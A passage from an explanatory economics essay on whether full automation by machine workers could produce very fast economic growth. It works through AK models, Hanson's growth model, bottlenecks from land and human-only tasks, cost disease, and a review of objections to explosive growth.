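| Unlimited | No ceiling | 1.50 | 1.19 |

So with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of saving could double output. The lower rows go far beyond anything economists have observed, because no country has multiplied its machines tenfold without also adopting new kinds of machine. But the estimates for modest increases rest on real experience, and they suggest that returns diminish, if anything, faster than Solow's model assumes.

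People ran the machines in every one of these economies. The record therefore supports Hanson's account of why growth is slow today, but it cannot show how fast an economy would grow if machines no longer needed people. The elasticity cannot show this either, because it describes how firms respond to prices with the methods they already have. Labour's share of income in American manufacturing has fallen by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. With an elasticity below 1, cheaper machines would have raised that share, so Oberfield and Raval attribute the fall to changes in technology, including automation. Replacing a factory's machinists with mechanical ones would be such a change, and the elasticity between lathes and human machinists would no longer limit the factory's output.

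## Theory: what changes when machines replace workers

In Solow's model, investment stops producing growth because the number of machines rises while the number of workers stays the same. Suppose factories can build the workers too. Output still depends on equipment and workers, here F and W, but owners now buy both from a factory. To keep the algebra short, let a machine worker cost the same as a unit of equipment, as in the lathe workshop, so that total capital is K = F + W. With B for the level of technology,

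Y = B F^a W^(1−a)

Owners get the most from their capital when the last dollar spent on equipment adds as much output as the last dollar spent on machine workers. This happens when equipment makes up a share a of the capital and machine workers the rest. If a is one third, two thirds of all capital consists of machine workers. Putting F = aK and W = (1−a)K into the production function gives

Y = B (aK)^a ((1−a)K)^(1−a) = [B a^a (1−a)^(1−a)] × K = AK

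The two exponents add up to 1, so K appears on its own, and everything in the square brackets is constant. An economy with twice the capital has twice the lathes and twice the operators, and produces twice as much. This is the AK model. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year.

Capital grows by sAK − δK a year, and dividing by K gives the formula that Jones tested on rich countries:

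g = sA − δ

None of the terms on the right-hand side of the formula shrinks as capital accumulates, so growth continues at the same rate even without innovation. Jones's data contradicted the formula, but people ran the machines in the countries he studied, so his result may not apply to an economy where machines replace workers.

### How quickly capital must pay for itself

The formula allows any growth rate, depending on the value of A. Suppose capital is worth three times a year's output, close to the ratio in Solow's model with 20% saving. Then A is 1/3. The table shows how long output takes to double for this value of A and two higher ones, with depreciation of 5% a year.

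| Output per unit of capital (per year) | Doubling time, saving 20% | Doubling time, saving 50% | Doubling time, saving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 42 years | 5.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 4.6 years | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| 8.4 | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month |

With A at 1/3 and 20% saving, the fully automated economy grows by only 1.7% a year, more slowly than today's world economy. Capital no longer has diminishing returns, but most saving goes into replacing worn-out capital. If owners reinvest everything, growth rises to 28% a year and output doubles in about two and a half years.

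For output to double in a month, g must be 8.3 per year, so even with full reinvestment A must be about 8.4. As in the lathe example, capital must then produce its own value in about six weeks. At the three-to-one ratio of capital to output, this takes three years, so capital would need to be about 25 times as productive. Depreciation hardly matters at this speed. If a fifth of all machines wore out each year, the required A would rise only to 8.5.

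Cheap machine workers could supply part of this increase. The three-to-one ratio includes equipment and buildings but not workers, because employers don't buy people. An automated economy also has to build its workforce, which lowers output per unit of capital. But if machine workers cost little, owners can assign more of them to each lathe and run it through the night, which raises output per unit of capital.

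How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between equipment and workers of either kind. With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of free workers would at most triple the output of the existing equipment. A would reach 1, and output could double no faster than every nine months. With an elasticity of 0.3, the shortest doubling time would be about 17 months. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the estimates from present-day firms, but they suggest that even with free labour, monthly doubling requires equipment that factories can reproduce far faster than they do now.

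The Cobb-Douglas case has no such limit, but the numbers become absurd. A machine worker would have to cost about as much as a present-day worker produces in three and a half days, and would work with about 1/650 as much equipment.

The formula also holds only if every new machine starts work as soon as someone pays for it. If machines took a month to build and install, then with A at 8.4 and full reinvestment, output would double in 1.6 months instead of one. If they took a year, it would double in about five months. Fast growth therefore requires short construction times as well as a short payback time.

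### When machines replace people imperfectly

Growth can continue without innovation even if machines are not perfect replacements for people. It is enough that they replace people easily, with an elasticity of substitution well above 1. With the same starting values as in the earlier example, where capital earns a third of income, the production function is

Y = ( (1/3) K^ρ + (2/3) L^ρ )^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

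When the elasticity is above 1, ρ is positive, and the labour term becomes negligible beside the capital term as capital accumulates. Output approaches (1/3)^(1/ρ) times K. The return to capital still falls, as in Solow's model, but never below (1/3)^(1/ρ). If the saving rate times this minimum return exceeds the depreciation rate, growth never stops.

If capital is worth three times a year's output at the start, an elasticity of 2 puts the floor at 1/27, or 3.7% a year. That is less than the 5% of capital that wears out each year, so even if people saved everything, growth would eventually stop unless the elasticity were above about 2.4. Even perfect substitution raises the floor only to 11%, today's return on one more machine, and output then doubles every eleven years at best. An elasticity above 1 is therefore a weak guide to how fast the economy can grow. Fast growth requires machine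 workers that produce a lot for what they cost.

Several economists have added robots to growth models of this kind. Steigum (2011), in *Robotics and Growth*, found that an economy whose robots easily replace workers will either settle into a steady state or grow for ever. If it grows for ever, a subsidy for saving can permanently raise its growth rate. Nomaler and Verspagen (2018), in *Perpetual growth, distribution, and robots*, found that income per head can grow even if technology does not improve, as long as the machines are advanced enough to begin with.

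Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, reached a similar result in a model with ordinary machines, which need workers, and robots, which replace them perfectly. But Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, found a flaw that they think invalidates Prettner's main findings. Prettner did not require both kinds of capital to earn the same return, as they must when savers can invest in either. The derivation of Y = AK above does require equal returns, so this criticism does not undermine its conclusion that growth could continue forever.

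Owners might start building machine workers without any sudden invention. Trammell and Korinek describe a Cobb-Douglas model in which a machine worker becomes worth buying once the equipment per human worker exceeds a/(1−a) times the machine worker's price, where a is capital's share of income. If a is one third, the threshold is half the price. Ordinary technical progress keeps raising equipment per worker, and wages with it, so even an expensive machine worker eventually becomes profitable. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come eventually, as long as somebody can build machines that do all the work at some finite cost. The argument doesn't establish when, and if the machines are very expensive, it could be centuries away.

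Savings also have to fund the machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines, including machine workers, cover all the investment that further automation needs. Before that point, part of the money comes from workers' savings, so automation that cuts workers' incomes too quickly can reduce the savings it depends on. The formula above leaves out this problem because it holds s constant.

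Machines might also multiply faster than consumption grows. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines without human help, but people and machines together make consumer goods according to a Cobb-Douglas production function. Consumption then grows at the growth rate of capital multiplied by a, the exponent on capital. If a is one third and the stock of machines doubles every month, consumption doubles every three months. If people and machines substitute for each other less easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes, consumption growth eventually depends on technology that makes people more productive, however fast the machines multiply.

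### Hanson's growth model

Hanson built a full growth model with machine workers about fifteen years before he wrote the post on monthly doubling. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper from 2001, treats machine workers as computers, which become cheaper every year. The production function is

Y = T L^α K^β M^γ

Here T stands for general technology, L for labour (human workers plus machine workers), M for ordinary computers and K for all other capital, including education. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input yields less than double the output. Hanson chose this to keep growth from accelerating without limit, and it makes the model more conservative than AK.

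Let x be the growth rate of general technology, n that of the human workforce, and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson assumes that interest rates stay constant when growth is steady. Investors then add ordinary capital as fast as output grows, at rate g. They add computers faster, at rate g + p, because the same money buys more of them each year. While people do all the work that M cannot do, the growth of output is

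g = x + αn + βg + γ(g + p)

which rearranges to

g = (x + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

When machine workers become cheap enough to build, they soon outnumber people, and investors add them at the same rate as computers. In the equation, g + p takes the place of n, and the result is

g = (x + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The human workforce grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. The price of computers halves every two years, which makes p equal to 0.347. With these figures,

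before: g = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 0.043

after: g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 0.45

In the model, output doubles every 16 years before machines replace workers and every 18 months afterwards. Hanson also raises all three exponents by 20%, lowering x so that growth before machine labour stays the same. The doubling time after machines replace workers then falls below six months. In another variant, people prefer human beings for some services, and these jobs keep an exponent of 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months.

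The first four rows of the table are Hanson's own cases. The others apply his equation to cases he did not report.

| Case | Continuous growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | 0.043 | 16 years |
| Machine labour | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Machine labour, exponents 20% larger | 1.5 | 5.5 months |
| Machine labour, some jobs stay human | 0.31 | 27 months |
| Machine labour, half of it at constant prices | 0.26 | 32 months |
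| Human labour, constant computer prices | 0.029 | 24 years |
| Machine labour, constant computer prices | 0.043 | 16 years |

Replication alone adds little to growth in this model, as the last two rows show. If computers stopped getting cheaper, replacing people with machine workers would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3% a year. About nine tenths of the 45% growth rate comes from falling computer prices. Machine labour matters mainly because it raises the share of the economy's inputs that benefit from rapid progress in computers from 2% to 27%.

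The cost of computing has fallen faster than the assumed rate of halving every two years, which is a decline of 29% a year. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. But a bricklaying machine also needs motors, joints and a body, and there is no particular reason to expect their prices to follow those of computer chips. If half of machine labour were priced like chips and the other half like ordinary capital, the doubling time would be 32 months instead of 18.

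Replication contributes so little because Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77, which leaves 23% for inputs that investment cannot increase. Trammell and Korinek use a similar equation but set this share at 5%, based on natural resources' share of income. With technology improving by 1% a year, full automation then produces growth of 0.01/0.05, or 20% a year, even if computer prices don't fall. As the share shrinks towards zero, the equation approaches the AK model. The choice between 23% and 5% therefore matters about as much as whether machines can replace workers at all.

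Hanson also ignores depreciation and lets new capital start work instantly, both of which make growth faster in his model. But he makes it slower by holding the pace of invention fixed in his main cases, even when output is growing ten times as fast as before.

He checked whether the results depend on machines suddenly becoming able to do every job. In a more detailed version, computers take over jobs one by one, starting where people have the smallest advantage. Growth before and after full automation is much the same as in the simple model, but the shift to full automation can be quick. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. This calculation assumes that output per person is already growing by 22% a year. Separating hardware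 from software and education also leaves the main results intact.

### Growth that keeps accelerating

In the cases so far, the economy grows at a constant rate, fast or slow, once machines have replaced workers. Growth accelerates if A keeps rising. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital becomes 10% more productive each year, the workforce is constant, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Little changes for decades, but after about 70 years growth "goes off the charts". The delay is long partly because the floor under the return to capital is tiny when the elasticity is only slightly above 1, so productivity has to rise for decades before the floor matters.

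Nordhaus calls this a singularity, although output in his simulation is finite at every date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes growth of this kind from growth that would become infinite by a particular date. He is writing about AI systems that improve AI, but the distinction also applies to output. For example, if the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 7% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 30 years. Output cannot become infinite, so the model must fail before that date, though it may describe the path well for a while.

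Output becomes infinite in finite time if the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each time output doubles. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which data makes growth accelerate in this way. Every task performed produces data, which makes machines better at that task and lets them take over new ones. More output therefore produces more data, which raises output further. Data never wears out, and in the model output becomes infinite in finite time even if each additional piece of data is much less useful than the last. If the amount of capital is fixed, the same process is slow, and people keep a dwindling share of tasks for a very long time.

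Nordhaus had to assume steady progress from outside the model and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. Farboodi and colleagues need neither assumption, because in their model automation itself gradually turns capital into a substitute for labour. They do assume that more data can keep raising the productivity of machines indefinitely. If machines could learn everything useful about a task from a finite amount of data, their productivity would stop rising and growth would become steady.

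Construction time is another obstacle. Ord shows that infinite growth in finite time is impossible unless the time each feedback loop takes shrinks towards zero. A loop that includes making machines takes at least as long as making one machine. Doubling times could fall for a while, but this acceleration would stop once builders could not work any faster.

Hanson's 2001 paper includes a simple accelerating case in which technology improves with experience of production. He set the strength of this effect to match past growth of 4.3% a year. If machines then take over just enough work to lower human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, output doubles every 13 months. At 0.24, the economy accelerates without limit. This model is too sensitive to be a good guide, because it goes from ordinary growth to unlimited acceleration when machines take over 4% of human work. Hanson relied on the steadier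 version for his main results.

Automated research can have the same effect as learning by doing. Economists usually describe it with two numbers. The first, λ, measures how much faster technology advances when research effort increases, and the second, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. AI research also has ideas that work only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data.

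If machines do all the research but production still needs people, growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that λ is about a third of β for the whole economy, which is too low for growth to accelerate. The ratio of λ to β seems to be above 1 for AI software and about 5 for computer chips, but both figures leave out contributions from other industries.

If machines also do all the production, research effort can grow as fast as capital. In an AK economy, capital grows exponentially even without technological progress, so research effort always outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Growth then accelerates whatever the values of λ and β.

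Growth could accelerate even if other inputs were somewhat scarce. When λ is a third of β, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies acceleration as long as a 1% increase in both capital and machine labour raises output by more than two thirds of 1%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives nearly the same threshold, 0.68%, and judges that present economies are well above it. Some acceleration after full automation is therefore likely, but it could be short and could end before world output grows by 30% a year.

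Trammell and Korinek review these models in the *Annual Review of Economics* (2026) and conclude that full automation of production would "dramatically raise the growth rate", and that this result is robust. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. Growth rises in nearly all the models, but the size of the increase depends on A and on saving. Trammell and Korinek make an exception for economies in which machines replicate slowly or people save very little, such as the automated economy that saves 20% and grows by 1.7% a year.

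None of this has shown up in economic data yet. Nordhaus applied six tests to American figures up to about 2015, including whether productivity growth was rising and whether capital was taking a larger share of income. Four were negative or ambiguous. The other two were weakly positive, but if their trends continued, growth would not reach 20% a year for about a century or more. Trammell and Korinek report that newer data, up to 2025, do not change these conclusions. But the tests would miss a sudden advance in machine labour, because it would break the trend.

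### Wages

The same models give different results for wages. If a machine can do everything a worker does, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs. In the simplest case, output is AK + BL, where B is what a worker can produce alone, and the wage stays at B while the economy grows. In Hanson's model, the wage falls with the price of computers, halving every two years. After ten years it is 1/32 of its starting level, while total output is 90 times larger. People who own a constant share of the capital become very rich, but people who have only their labour to sell might not earn enough to live on.

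If machines are good but imperfect replacements for workers, wages can rise very fast. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, even though labour's share of income is approaching zero. This happens because people become scarce relative to machines, which makes their remaining advantages valuable. But in the model by Farboodi and colleagues, where machines keep taking over tasks, wages rise at first and then stagnate.

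Wages may also fall before they recover. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, found that automation is good for growth but increases inequality, and that real wages fall at first in their main model. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), full automation makes wages collapse, but automated research can raise them again by speeding up technical progress.

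Wages also depend on equipment, because machine workers compete with people for it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) considers a case where the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is 2. More AI then raises wages only if the elasticity between equipment and the combined workforce is above about two thirds. Gechert and colleagues' preferred range for capital and labour is below that. If that range also applies when part of the workforce is machines, more AI would lower wages. Trammell and Korinek describe a related way workers could lose, in which owners stop investing in the equipment that makes people productive because robots earn them more.

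Jobs that customers want only humans to do could allow wages to rise eventually. In Hanson's variant with an exponent of 0.05 for such jobs, wages drop to a fifth of their former level if the change happens all at once. They then grow by about 30% a year, along with output per person, and recover within five and a half years. These jobs also lengthen the economy's doubling time from 18 months to 27.

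## Theory: tasks and inputs that machines cannot reproduce

The workshop with mechanical machinists grew by 40% a year as long as it had enough steel and floor space. Other factories can make more steel, but not more floor space. As lathes fill the building, each additional lathe and its machinist add less output than the pair before. The AK model avoids this problem by assuming that factories can make everything production needs. If even one necessary input is fixed, diminishing returns come back, and the important question is how soon they slow growth.

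### Land

Let N stand for a fixed input, which economists usually call land, and x for the share of income that its owners receive. K is all capital, including machine workers, and T is general technology. If machines do all the work and land's share of income stays constant,

Y = T K^(1−x) N^x

Dividing by K gives output per unit of capital:

Y/K = T (N/K)^x

Since N never changes, this ratio falls as capital accumulates, unless technology improves fast enough to make up for it. A 1% rise in capital raises output by only (1 − x)%. If technology improves at rate a,

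growth of output = a + (1 − x) × growth of capital

As Trammell and Korinek point out, this is Solow's model with land in the place of workers, so capital and output again end up growing at the same rate g:

g = a + (1 − x)g, so g = a/x

Saving has no effect on long-run growth here either, and without innovation growth stops. But land's share of income is much smaller than labour's. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and Trammell and Korinek report that this share is not noticeably rising. The smaller this share is, the faster the economy can grow for a given rate of innovation. The table assumes technology improves by 1% a year.

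| Fixed input's share of income | Long-run growth (per year) | Doubling time | Output per unit of capital after capital grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.03 | 23 years | 10% of its starting level |
| 23% (Hanson's model) | 0.043 | 16 years | 20% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 3.5 years | 71% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 8 months | 93% |
| 0.12% | 8.3 | 1 month | 99% |

With technology improving by 1% a year, an economy could double every month forever only if fixed inputs earned about a thousandth of all income. If they earned 5%, technology would have to improve by about 42% a year.

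The last column matters more for Hanson's claim, because he expects monthly doubling to last only a year or so. If land's share of income is 5%, a thousandfold rise in capital lowers output per unit of capital by just 29%. Suppose capital begins by doubling every month, and ignore depreciation and innovation. The first ten doublings then take twelve months instead of ten, and the doubling time lengthens to 1.4 months. An economy that began by doubling every year would double about 36 times before its growth fell to 20% a year. Its capital would by then have multiplied about 60 billion times, so some other limit would surely have stopped it first. A small constant share of income for land therefore rules out permanent monthly doubling, but would only slightly slow a burst lasting about a year.

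This result depends heavily on the assumption that land's share stays constant. If the elasticity of substitution between land and capital is below 1, land's share rises towards 100% as capital accumulates, and output has a ceiling. With a starting share of 5% and an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise at most twentyfold, or a little over four doublings. With an elasticity of 0.3, it rises less than fourfold. Land's share has stayed small while economies have grown many times larger, which counts against such low elasticities. This evidence isn't conclusive, because taller buildings and better seeds have let each hectare house or produce more, which would hide the effect.

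*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, also uses history to estimate the risk of a bottleneck, without specifying which input would cause it. Economic growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farmers, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, slow population growth. A simple rule for estimating from a short record how likely an event is to happen again gives a 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. The calculation rests on a single past event, and Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a figure well below 40% after considering how much land and energy remain.

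Land also affects wages. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, both compete for the same land, and wages fall as machines become more productive and more numerous. If they are imperfect substitutes, then under Trammell and Korinek's condition better machines raise wages only when the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 1 divided by land's share. With a 5% share for land, the threshold is 20, so machines would have to be very close substitutes for people for wages to fall.

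### Tasks that only people can do

Human time is also a fixed input, and a much more expensive one than land. Full automation removes the need for it by definition, but machines might become able to do almost everything and still leave some necessary work to people. Joseph Zeira published a model in 1998 that breaks production down into tasks, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) used a model of this kind to study AI. In these models every task is necessary, machines can do some of them, and automation increases the number they can do.

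The elasticity of substitution now applies to tasks instead of capital and labour. It measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. It is probably low, because extra welding is of little use in a house that still needs wiring.

Suppose production consists of twenty equally important tasks, and 100 people do them, five to a task. Engineers then build a machine worker that is as good as a person at nineteen of the tasks but cannot do the twentieth. For simplicity, suppose also that equipment grows in proportion to the number of workers. The first 100 machine workers bring the workforce to 200, enough for ten on each task. Ten people do the twentieth task, and the other ninety work alongside the machines on the rest. Every task now gets twice as much work, so output doubles.

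This can continue until 1,900 machine workers do the nineteen tasks and all 100 people do the twentieth. Output is then twenty times what it was. Until then, a new machine worker is worth as much as a new person, and the elasticity between tasks makes no difference because all twenty expand together. More generally, according to Trammell and Korinek, people become a bottleneck only when there are more machines per automated task than people per remaining task.

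After that, more machines can only add to tasks that already have plenty of workers. However many machines the economy builds, output stays at twenty times its starting level with an elasticity of zero, approaches 72 times with an elasticity of 0.3, and approaches 400 times with an elasticity of 0.5.

Binder uses this reasoning to answer the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, and Binder thinks engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

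Jones and Tonetti (2026) get a much smaller number. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they consider machines that become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, and calculate that output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At their preferred value of 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold. Their number is smaller because their formula keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, so workers replaced by machines do not move to those tasks. The table compares the two approaches.

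| Tasks left to people | Growth before people become a bottleneck | Ceiling if freed workers move, elasticity 0.3 | Ceiling if freed workers move, elasticity 0.5 | Ceiling if nobody moves, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 in 10 | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 72-fold | 400-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1 in 100 | 100-fold | 720-fold | 10,000-fold | 7.2-fold |

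Moving workers also matters in less extreme cases. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and they assume this work is a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 18%. If the displaced office workers took up physical work and were as good at it as the people already doing it, the gain would be about 48%.

How well Binder's answer holds therefore depends on what the last tasks are and how fast the economy grows. Most people could learn to help in a nursing home within months, but an electrician takes years to train, and few people could become surgeons. An economy that doubles every year takes more than four years to grow twentyfold, which gives people time to retrain and engineers time to work on the twentieth task. An economy that doubles every month grows that much in four months and ten days. Output that doubles every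 month for a year grows 4,096-fold, so to avoid a bottleneck, people could be necessary for no more than one task in 4,096. Hanson's condition that machines replace "almost all" workers is thus far harder to meet at his growth rate than at Binder's.

Reaching the ceilings would also take a practically unlimited number of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the same hundredfold gain for one task in ten, but they warn that all the computing hardware that existed when they wrote could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the American labour force. Output would therefore approach a ceiling only as fast as factories could build the machines.

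### How much automation has contributed so far

The task model also explains why growth has been steady through two centuries of automation. Each time machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, people concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and capital is plentiful, output per worker grows at a constant rate equal to that fraction divided by 1 − σ. Automation has the same effect as making workers more productive, and it prevents diminishing returns to machines.

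No official statistics record what share of tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one. For private business as a whole, the estimates rise from a third of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

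Combining these estimates with official data on output, capital and labour, Jones and Tonetti find that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. They estimate that if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had never taken over another task, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87% less by 2023. On this estimate, better machines produced most of the growth, but only because they kept taking over new tasks, since improvement at the tasks they already did would soon have made little difference.

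Computing power has grown enormously, yet computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

The exact figures are less reliable. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' advantage over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version used an elasticity of 0.5 and put the lost productivity growth at 134%, more than the total growth. The 87% figure comes from the March version, which uses 0.3. Between the two versions, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, put automation's contribution to economic growth at around half.

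### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then let the process run forward. In their simulations, automation raises output, more output pays for more research, and research makes machines good enough to take over more tasks. Whether this loop feeds on itself depends on one number:

(improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

If this ratio is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. In the case where AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, people improve by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7% and initial growth is 3%. The ratio is then (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or just under 1. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 and rises very slowly towards a long-run rate of 19% a year.

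In the other case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The automation rate is about 4%, which makes the number about 2. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

If AI follows the pattern of past automation, growth is indistinguishable for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks for ever. Growth then explodes under full automation, but if people keep 3% of tasks, it eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly concludes that growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest.

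These simulations mostly concern how long automation takes to finish, while Hanson and Binder ask what happens afterwards, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Once automation is complete, Jones and Tonetti's model becomes an AK model with rising productivity, which is consistent with Hanson and Binder's conclusions. The model also fixes investment at 20% of output throughout, although owners would have good reason to invest more if returns stopped diminishing.

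A reply on a personal blog, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), argues that the low elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so almost everything depends on when general-purpose robots can work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The main evidence is that AI systems can complete increasingly long software tasks, and Bayesian Investor assumes that physical work will follow the same trend. That assumption is bold, but no riskier than the slow simulation's assumption that a trend measured from 1950 to 2023 also describes AI that can learn most kinds of work.

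### When machines can do all the necessary work

In the 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Output then becomes the sum of an amount proportional to computing power and an amount proportional to human labour, and it grows because computing power grows. A person's wage settles at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. People still work and earn, but labour's share of income approaches zero.

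Restrepo's distinction helps with the examples in this debate. Jones and Tonetti think that people will keep certain jobs for at least several decades, among them comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only rewiring has much to do with building factories. Binder argues that an economy of machines that make machines needs automated construction, machining and assembly, and that its growth does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Kindergarten teaching can therefore be a bottleneck in supplying what households want to buy without affecting how fast robots multiply.

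New kinds of work might also keep appearing as fast as machines take over old ones. Trammell and Korinek accept that lists of today's occupations may therefore make full automation look closer than it is. But people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Once machines have all of them, they can do any new task a person could do.

### Cost disease and what GDP measures

A kindergarten teacher looks after about as many children as a teacher did fifty years ago, while a factory worker produces far more than one did then. Schools must still raise teachers' pay roughly in line with factory pay, or the teachers will leave. Teaching therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, even though nothing has gone wrong in the schools. Economists call this cost disease, an idea from William Baumol's work on the performing arts.

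Cost disease matters for the speed of growth because GDP weights each product by what people spend on it. If goods make up 80% of spending and their quantity grows by 10%, while services do not grow, GDP rises by 8%. As goods become cheap and plentiful, people may spend a shrinking share of their income on them, so further growth in goods adds less and less to GDP.

Suppose households buy everything the economy produces. They spend 80% of their income on goods made by machines, whose output doubles every month, and 20% on services that only people provide, whose output stays the same. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5.

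| Month | Output of goods | Share of spending on goods | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 6% | 4.7 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.1% | 5.0 |

Physical output could double twelve times in a year while GDP rose only fivefold and then stopped growing. Both figures could be accurate, because people with four thousand times as many manufactured goods would mostly want more of something else.

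The result depends on the assumptions. If people kept spending 80% of their income on goods, GDP would rise 776-fold in the year. Services could also expand, because factory workers replaced by machines could provide them. GDP counts investment as well as consumption, so if half of all spending went on new machines and their number doubled monthly, GDP would double at least every two months, whatever households did with the rest. GDP therefore stays fairly close to physical output while owners reinvest most of what they produce, and falls behind once people begin to consume it.

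Ordinary measurement error is a smaller problem. Statistical agencies can be slow to count new products, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite studies that found no consistent bias in rich countries' early GDP estimates. Counting free digital content, which GDP leaves out, would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to measured American growth between 1995 and 2014.

The size of the human part of the economy is hard to predict. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, cites an essay by Imas, who argues that if AI makes ordinary goods cheap, demand may shift towards things whose value depends on a particular person, such as care, teaching or live performance. Trammell and Korinek add religious services and the supervision of AI itself, and note that people still spend a good deal on horses and sailing boats long after engines replaced them. The variant of Hanson's model with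 some human-only jobs gave such work a small, constant share.

Latham-Proença finds no evidence good enough to choose a single figure for the share of work automated, so tries several. If growth is 2% a year now and would be 18% with full automation, automating three-quarters of the work that people do today gives 12.1%, and automating half gives 7.7%. These growth rates are interpolated along a curve between the two end points. They can describe a transition but not permanent growth, because in the underlying model returns to capital diminish as long as people do some of the necessary tasks.

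### Erdil and Besiroglu's grades

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including land, unautomated tasks and GDP statistics. They judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth, again meaning more than 30% a year. The table gives six of their verdicts.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The rewards for allowing it would be enormous, and restrictions would have to hold worldwide for decades | Unlikely |
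| Land, energy or another fixed input will run short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Research will become too hard | Machine workers can multiply without new ideas | Very unlikely |
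| GDP statistics will miss the growth | Past estimates show no consistent bias | Unlikely |

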